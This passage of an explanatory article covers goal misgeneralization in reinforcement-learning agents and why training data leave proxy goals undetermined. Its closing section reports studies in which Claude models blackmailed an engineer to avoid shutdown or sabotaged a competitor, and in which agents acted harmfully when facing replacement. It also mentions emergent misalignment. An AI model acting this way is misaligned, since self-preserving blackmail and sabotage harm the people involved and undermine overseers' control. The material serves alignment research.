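A larger shift isn't always easier to detect. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares its detector, PRISM, with 22 others on natural, medical and industrial images. In some settings, several detectors based on the raw class scores did worse on the most extreme shifts. Plain confidence had an average AUROC of 70.8%, but only 40.0% on one set of endoscopic video, which means that the classifier tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

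PRISM averaged 93.9%. It combines features from early and late layers and finds the directions in which they usually vary. It then multiplies how unusual an image is along those directions by how much of its feature vector lies outside them. Many of its errors on natural images involved either classes that closely resemble familiar ones or an unfamiliar object in a small part of a familiar scene.

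These results don't carry over to large inputs. PRISM first rescales each layer's features to length 1. Along a ray in a ReLU network, the direction of those features generally approaches the direction they would have if the network had no biases, so PRISM's score levels off too. The direction of the ray determines whether the score levels off at a value that would flag the input.

Object detectors must locate an object before they can classify it, so they can also fail by missing it. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector that used plain confidence to reject unknown objects flagged 11.0% of the near ones and only 5.7% of the far ones. It also mistook fewer of the far objects for known classes, which suggests that it overlooked most of them.

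### What an alarm buys an agent

An alarm lets an agent do something other than follow its policy. Hein and colleagues suggest consulting other sensors or a doctor, and Meinke and colleagues suggest calling a human operator or switching to a safe state. A loss with a cautious default can have a similar effect without a separate detector. Either way, the agent needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is often safe for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway.

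False alarms also add up. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will stop an agent about 50 times in 1,000 ordinary steps. A more lenient threshold reduces the interruptions but misses more unfamiliar inputs, and the detector already missed between 37% and 61% of them on the near shifts above.

The detector helps only if it flags the input as unfamiliar, which it sometimes does for new combinations of familiar features. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, as "camel" and "desert" might. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which takes the correlation into account, is about 1 when both features are one standard deviation above average. It is 40 when one feature is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, although neither value is unusual on its own.

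This works only if the network represents both features. In the video game where Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, an agent can earn full reward in training by running to the end of the level, without representing the coin. Moving the coin might then barely change the agent's internal features, so a detector that relies on them would give no warning when the agent ran past the coin.

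## Does goal misgeneralization happen far from the training data?

In the published experiments, goal misgeneralization mostly happens on inputs of ordinary size. Agents pursue a wrong goal when a change separates two things that always went together in training, such as a coin and the end of a level. The theorems about rays don't cover such changes. A better explanation is that the training data leave some directions untested.

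### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

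An agent that ignores the coin often touches it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on repairing this failure, a baseline that ignored the coin got it 55.5% of the time, and a normally trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the trained agent's reward.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, the failure became much rarer. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins across the whole level, including the four-fifths where they had never seen one. The agents needed some examples with the coin away from the end of the level, but not examples of every position.

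Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many "distinguishing" levels agents need to learn the intended goal in three simulated mazes. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly on the intended one. In two of the mazes, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%.

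They also prove that such a policy can earn nearly optimal reward in training. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this policy. The theorem doesn't show how likely that is.

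### What changed in the other experiments

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments in mazes. In the last one, the agent needed a key to open each chest and earned rewards only for opening chests.

| Training | Test | Behaviour in the test | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner | New combination |
| Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time | New combination, with an unfamiliar shape |
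| Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests | New proportions |

None of these changes makes the input large. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' versions, the agents observe a grid of zeros and ones, so we can calculate the change exactly. If the cheese has its own layer of the grid, moving it turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the input vector keeps its length and moves by only √2. In their version of the last maze, training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the grid holds 13 of these objects either way.

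Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the partner skilfully around obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, doing far worse than a random policy even though it could observe its own rewards.

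Flipping an observation makes it unfamiliar but no larger. The bad partner combined two things the agent had never experienced together, following a partner and losing reward. The size of the input therefore can't explain why flipping destroyed the agent's competence while the bad partner redirected it.

In another of their experiments, the agent caused the shift itself. It earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Without monsters, its input grid of zeros and ones contains fewer ones, so that part of the input is smaller. The number of shields it carries is also an input and might exceed its usual range in training, but the game caps it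 at 10.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in a language model, Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model gets each value from the user before answering. It then handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it output "What's 6?"

### Can one linear rule pursue a goal?

The theorems about rays are arguably irrelevant to goal misgeneralization because they predict capability failures instead. To pursue a goal competently, an agent usually has to respond differently to different situations. Far along a ray, however, a network follows a single linear rule, and a policy that chooses from a list of actions almost always settles on one of them.

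Suppose one input, such as a counter on the screen, grows to a value t while everything else varies as usual. Suppose also that in the outer region, each unit of t raises the score for "run right" by 0.5 relative to every other action, and the rest of the screen changes these differences by at most 10. Once t passes 20, the agent runs right whatever is in front of it, and fails at the first obstacle it has to jump over.

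The CoinRun agents also kept going right, but they jumped and dodged on the way, so they were still responding to what was in front of them.

Langosco and colleagues test this difference formally by comparing how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of simple "devices", which react to observations by fixed rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the goal-seeking explanation fits better. They applied the test to constructed paths on a grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was above 99.9% for one that led to the goal's old location, and 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

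The argument has exceptions. Outer regions can contain the training data, and some networks have only outer regions, so any competence they have must be there. A single region can also contain many different situations, and a linear rule can favour different actions from one situation to another.

The outcome also depends on which inputs grow. If every input grows by the same factor, the policy eventually behaves like the same network with its biases removed, which can still respond to obstacles. That network could be competent at the intended task, competent at something else, or incompetent.

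In simple control problems, one linear rule can pursue a wrong goal at any distance from the training data. Suppose a cart at position x moves by 0.5(m − x) at each step, where m is the position of a marker, so it halves its distance to the marker each time. In training, the marker always stood at the depot where the cart should stop. If someone moves the marker to 1,000, a cart starting at 0 goes to 500, 750, 875 and so on. This is goal misgeneralization with a large input, since the cart approaches the marker as competently as it did in training, but the marker is no longer at the depot. One linear rule is enough for this task because nothing blocks the cart's way or limits its speed.

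### Distant features and learned values

An input of ordinary size might produce unusually large values inside a network. The later layers are often themselves a piecewise-linear network, so the theorems could apply to those values. This would extend the prediction of capability failure to more kinds of input, but it wouldn't explain why an agent stays competent.

The CoinRun agent's internal features may not even move far from those seen in training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let such agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

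Agents that search for high-valued outcomes are a more serious problem for the argument. Such an agent can get its competence from the search and its goal from a linear score. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. The user's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three and stops most of all. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain her past choices equally well, because she always chose the nonstop flight. An assistant with those weights searches just as well but books expensive night flights. Its score is linear everywhere, and the flights need not be unusual.

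The CoinRun agents, however, did not simply maximise their learned values. Each had a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward during training, and the policy and the critic learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to states near the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the states with the highest values.

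### A direction missing from the data

The closest link to the geometry is Xu and colleagues' condition that training data should cover every direction. If two features always vary together, the data contain no examples of what happens when they vary separately.

Suppose a network receives an intended feature, s, and a proxy feature that always equals 3s in training. The correct output is s. A linear fit with weights w₁ and w₂ is exact whenever

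w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, and (0, 1/3) use only the proxy. The smallest weights that fit the training data, measured by the sum of their squares, are (0.1, 0.3). Gradient descent starting from zero reaches them because every training input is a multiple of (1, 3), so each step changes the weights only along that direction.

Now let the features conflict, with an input of (1, −3). The correct output is 1, but the network computes

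0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8

The sign is wrong, so the network is following the proxy. But (1, −3) has the same length as the training input (1, 3), and each of its values is common in training.

A very wide ReLU network without biases makes the same mistake when trained in the NTK regime on (1, 3) with label 1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. Because the two inputs are opposite and so are their labels, the network learns an exactly linear function, 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂, and also returns −0.8 at (1, −3). At (10, −30) it returns −8. Linear growth makes the error larger, but training had already determined which feature the network follows.

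The outcome depends on the relative scale of the features. If the proxy is k times the intended feature, the output at (1, −k) is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). This is −0.8 for k = 3, zero for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 1/3, so the output has the sign of the larger feature. If both features have the same scale, the initial weights determine the sign, because training never changes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the outputs on the training data.

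An experiment with coloured lines resembles the case of equal scale. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. On a screen, pure yellow is red and green at full strength, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. They trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, then offered them a red line and a green one. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

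Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes largely from which channel an agent happened to use. Chance can also affect whether an agent stays competent. When choosing between a blue line and a yellow gem on textured backgrounds, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate, while others reached an object as quickly as before.

The flight example has a missing direction too. The smallest weights that put each of the user's choices ahead of the alternatives by a margin of at least 1 are about (0.12, −0.65, 0.46). These also favour expensive night flights. The nonstop flights she chose were always at night and usually cost more than the alternatives, so part of her preference for nonstop flights ends up in the weights on those features.

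### When the features sometimes disagree

If the proxy has the opposite sign in even a few training examples, only the weights (1, 0) give a linear fit to all the data, but gradient descent may take a long time to reach them.

| Share of conflicting examples | How much more slowly the missing direction is learned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 times |
| 2% | 140 times |
| 0.1% | 2,800 times |

This may help explain why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents still pursued the proxy when a few training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The linear example can't predict the thresholds they found, which also depend on the task and on how the agent explores.

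Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove a related result for linear networks trained on clustered data. Features of the largest clusters are learned first, and they can keep more influence even after training has converged. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles, a cluster with a share π of the data receives a weight of size

π / (σ² + π)

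where σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.0001, both weights are almost 1. Typical training images vary a lot within each group, so the imbalance can last.

Nonlinear networks can rely too much on a proxy in cases where linear networks mostly don't. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained networks on two features that each indicated the correct class most of the time. In one set of tests, one feature was right 90% of the time, and the other was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger. ReLU networks relied on the larger feature more than the statistically best classifier would, and the bias grew with depth. In further tests, linear networks showed little of this bias, while a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough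 to produce it.

These results limit what we can conclude from the (0.1, 0.3) example. Its linear network follows the proxy because the two features never disagree in training. If they disagree often enough, a linear network can learn to distinguish them, while a nonlinear one may still rely more on the larger feature. Tanh networks have no flat pieces, so piecewise linearity cannot be the general cause of this reliance.

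The example also assumes that features correspond to directions in the network's input. For large models, the relevant directions would have to be internal. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues that many internal features behave like directions, because researchers can often detect, add or remove them with linear methods. The essay calls its case speculative.

Something like the smallest-weight preference may also occur in language models. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers can start to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Here too, two solutions fit the training data and training tends to produce one of them, but this doesn't show that missing directions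 are the cause.

### Is alignment an extrapolation problem?

Some people see aligning AI with human intentions as largely a problem of extrapolation, because training examples alone never determine what a system should do in situations they don't cover. Similarly, an engineer who extends a line through measurements of a spring relies on knowing how springs behave, which no set of measurements could replace.

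This view fits the experiments well if extrapolation means leaving the set of inputs that training could have produced. The input (1, −3) is not large, but it lies 1.9 units from the line that contains all the training data. A level with the coin in the middle is also outside the set, because training always put the coin at the end. Advice to train on more data is therefore incomplete, since even a million more levels with the coin at the end would not determine how the agent behaves when the coin is elsewhere.

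However, the view doesn't predict which continuation a network will learn. That depends on the scale of the features, the architecture, the training method and sometimes the random seed. The view also doesn't cover mistakes in the training signal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the developers had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters preferred informative answers to harmful questions, the model was doing what its training rewarded rather than extrapolating.

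## What has predicted or prevented the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Researchers have had some success in predicting an agent's goals from its training history. They have prevented wrong goals mainly by training on situations where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. Neither approach uses the shape of the network's function far from the training data.

### Scoring what an agent prefers

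Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The main analysis covered 108 of them, of which 12 trained on a single object and 96 went on to a second stage with one of eight objects. The other 190 had distractors, objects that earned no reward, in at least part of their training.

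Each agent then faced 276 new kinds of maze, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

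Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The main group of agents never had to choose between objects in training, so nothing forced their choices to be this consistent.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence on later choices, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and the first object's shape.

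The order in which an agent trained on two goals mattered when the goals shared a feature. An agent that had already trained on another red object came to value red more when it trained on a red cross, and it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

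The scores summarise choices that an agent has already made. To predict choices from training alone, Brown and Young introduce latent policy gradients, a method that simulates how a few hidden quantities change during training:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape.
2. Represent the agent by ten numbers w, and set the value of an object to v = φ · Sw. The matrix S controls how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
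3. Turn values into choices. Between objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability e^vₐ / (e^vₐ + e^v_b + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps that increase P + τh(P). P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is the entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The second term stops the goal's value from growing forever.
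5. Start the next stage from the w that the last one produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

The adjustable settings come to 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. Each real agent has 4.8 million weights.

Without a distractor, every step in a stage moves w in the same direction, and the steps stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the stage runs to completion, w ends up at the nearest point where the goal has that value. The points where the goal has that value form a hyperplane, the equivalent in ten dimensions of a plane in three. Training on several goals in turn therefore projects w onto one hyperplane after another.

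The order effects appear in a small example where 1/τ is 1, every feature starts at zero, and S acts on each feature separately and in the same way.

| Training so far | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The red diamond already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training splits only the remaining 0.5 between red and diamond. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent favours the cross, although it trained on diamonds more recently. Reversing the order of training reverses the preference. If the second goal had been a blue diamond, its value would have started from zero, and the order would have made no difference.

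In the earlier example of two correlated features, the same rule gave the larger feature a weight of 0.3 and the smaller one 0.1. Here S plays the role of scale. When fitting starts from zero, the fitted matrix assigns about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape, and about 87% of a black cross's.

The table shows the average KL divergence between predicted and actual choices, where zero is perfect.

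| Prediction method | New training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method had 51% and 58% lower error than equal guessing on kinds of training that it had not been fitted to. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse, so order explains only a small part of the agents' behaviour. When fitted to all the agents, the method identified the favourite in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects and disregarded the chance of reaching neither.

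The method needs a list of the relevant features in advance. Colour and shape were enough here because the researchers built the objects from them, but nobody could have used a list without position to predict that CoinRun agents would run to the end of the level. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training algorithm.

These agents are ReLU networks, so the theorems about rays apply to them. But the test images are the same size as the training images and differ from them only in a few squares. The networks have 49,152 inputs and only 30,752 units in their first layer, so every image, familiar or not, lies in an outer region. Knowing that an image lies in an outer region therefore does not help predict which object an agent will choose. The method's own linear formula applies to ten object features, and the same simulation could be fitted to a network with no flat pieces.

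### When only the random seed changes

Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, so they could not measure how much chance contributed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by studying more than 1,000 agents. They rebuilt the maze test in which agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The original game shrank its images so much that the line disappeared from about half of them and the gem from about a fifth, so the preference found in the original test is weaker evidence.

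In the rebuilt maze, 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Changing only the seed could therefore turn an apparent preference for colour into one for shape.

An agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line depends in large part on which colour channel it uses to detect yellow. On black backgrounds, agents' choices between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in this choice. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

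Another result doesn't fit the explanation. A red line on a black background is visible in only one colour channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization in agents trained on it. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly.

Testing only a few agents can easily miss a rare preference. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a test of ten agents has a 98% chance of finding none.

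### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Regret is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the policy gets. Ordinary training minimises average regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy trained this way can pursue a proxy goal when the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, suggest why training might actually stop at such a policy. They analyse an idealised learner that, after n episodes, favours policies with a low value of

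nG + λ log n

G is the average regret, and λ measures the policy's complexity. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well. A simple policy with high regret beats a complex one with low regret until n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in G, where n is the number of episodes. If λ differs by 20, the switch comes after about 1,460 episodes when regret differs by 0.1, and after about 19,800 when it differs by 0.01. Levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal contribute little to average regret if they are rare, so the proxy can last a long time.

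Elliott and colleagues saw similar stages in a real agent that searched a grid for cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. During training, the agent at first moved up or left at random. Later it headed reliably towards the top left, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell and estimated complexity rose. This theory is also geometric, but it concerns the space of weights rather than inputs, and the link between the idealised learner and ordinary training remains unproved.

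Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. An adversary chooses levels that maximise the current policy's regret, and the agent trains on them. The adversary can fill training with levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, even if such levels are rare in ordinary training, so a policy that pursues the proxy can lose a lot of reward.

If the agent can see everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it is used on. The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise reward, because otherwise it could choose levels that no policy can solve, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

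The guarantee assumes that levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are available in training, and that the reward is correct in those levels. It also weakens when the agent cannot see everything relevant. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy can avoid regret in both. Training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce regret in other levels below this unavoidable amount.

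In their three mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two approximations of the adversary. One stores and reuses the levels with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, whereas every version of the adversary succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

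Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current reward with the highest it has ever received in that level. In the maze with keys and chests, agents seldom got a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels, so the estimate missed much of the regret there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

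The adversaries also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels at all, unless ACCEL's edits could create them.

### Could the far-region fixes change the goal?

In the example of correlated features, the smallest-weight linear network is trained on (1, 3) with label 1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. It follows the proxy, the second number, and returns −0.8 at (1, −3) instead of 1.

| Change | Output at (1, −3) |
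|---|---|
| None | −0.8 |
| Limit the output by applying tanh after training | −0.66 |
| Apply layer normalisation to the inputs | −1 |
| Lower confidence by dividing the output by 10 | −0.08 |
| Add the training example (10, 30) with label 10 | −0.8 |
| Add the training example (1, −3) with label 1 | 1 |

Limiting the output makes the error smaller but leaves its sign unchanged. The agents that pursued wrong goals in mazes already had bounded outputs, since they chose actions by probability. Layer normalisation can affect what a network learns, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to favour the intended goal. In this example, it turns (1, −3) and (−1, −3) into the same vector, so any network that fits the training data must follow the proxy.

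Lower confidence doesn't change which option ranks highest, but it can prompt an agent to ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested asking for help in CoinRun, with a supervisor that had trained on levels where the coin was in random places. Asking always improved the reward. However, agents that asked when they were uncertain about their next action mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the supervisor took over earlier in the level.

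An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did about as well as asking for help at random. Two comparison systems were trained on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. In all these tests, the supervisor's actions led to the coin, and the agent's own goal did not change.

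Wider training data can change the goal a network learns, but only if the new examples distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Adding (10, 30) extends the range of the data tenfold, which might help with large inputs, but the old weights already fit it perfectly. Adding (1, −3) rules out the proxy, even though this example is no larger than the original data. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

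The new examples may not need rewards. *CoinRun* reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal after it trained on levels with the coin at the end, then continued to learn without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Which alignment training carries over in language models

Developers of language models can't list every situation in which a wrong goal might affect a model's behaviour, so they need training that carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of such training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotage a competitor's research. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training.

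| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the training differs considerably from the test. This training worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test, with 1/28 of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,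 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training on situations that resemble the test. After this training, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from the training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like situations.

Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about misbehaving AIs. First-stage preferences persisted similarly in Brown and Young's agents. Consistent with this idea, training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

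Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same statements of preference between cheeses. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

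Li and colleagues used the same approach to reduce harmful actions by AI agents that learn they may be replaced. They first trained the models on documents explaining how the models should think about their own replacement, then on ordinary conversations that showed good behaviour. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, however, the second model's rate fell almost to zero without the documents.
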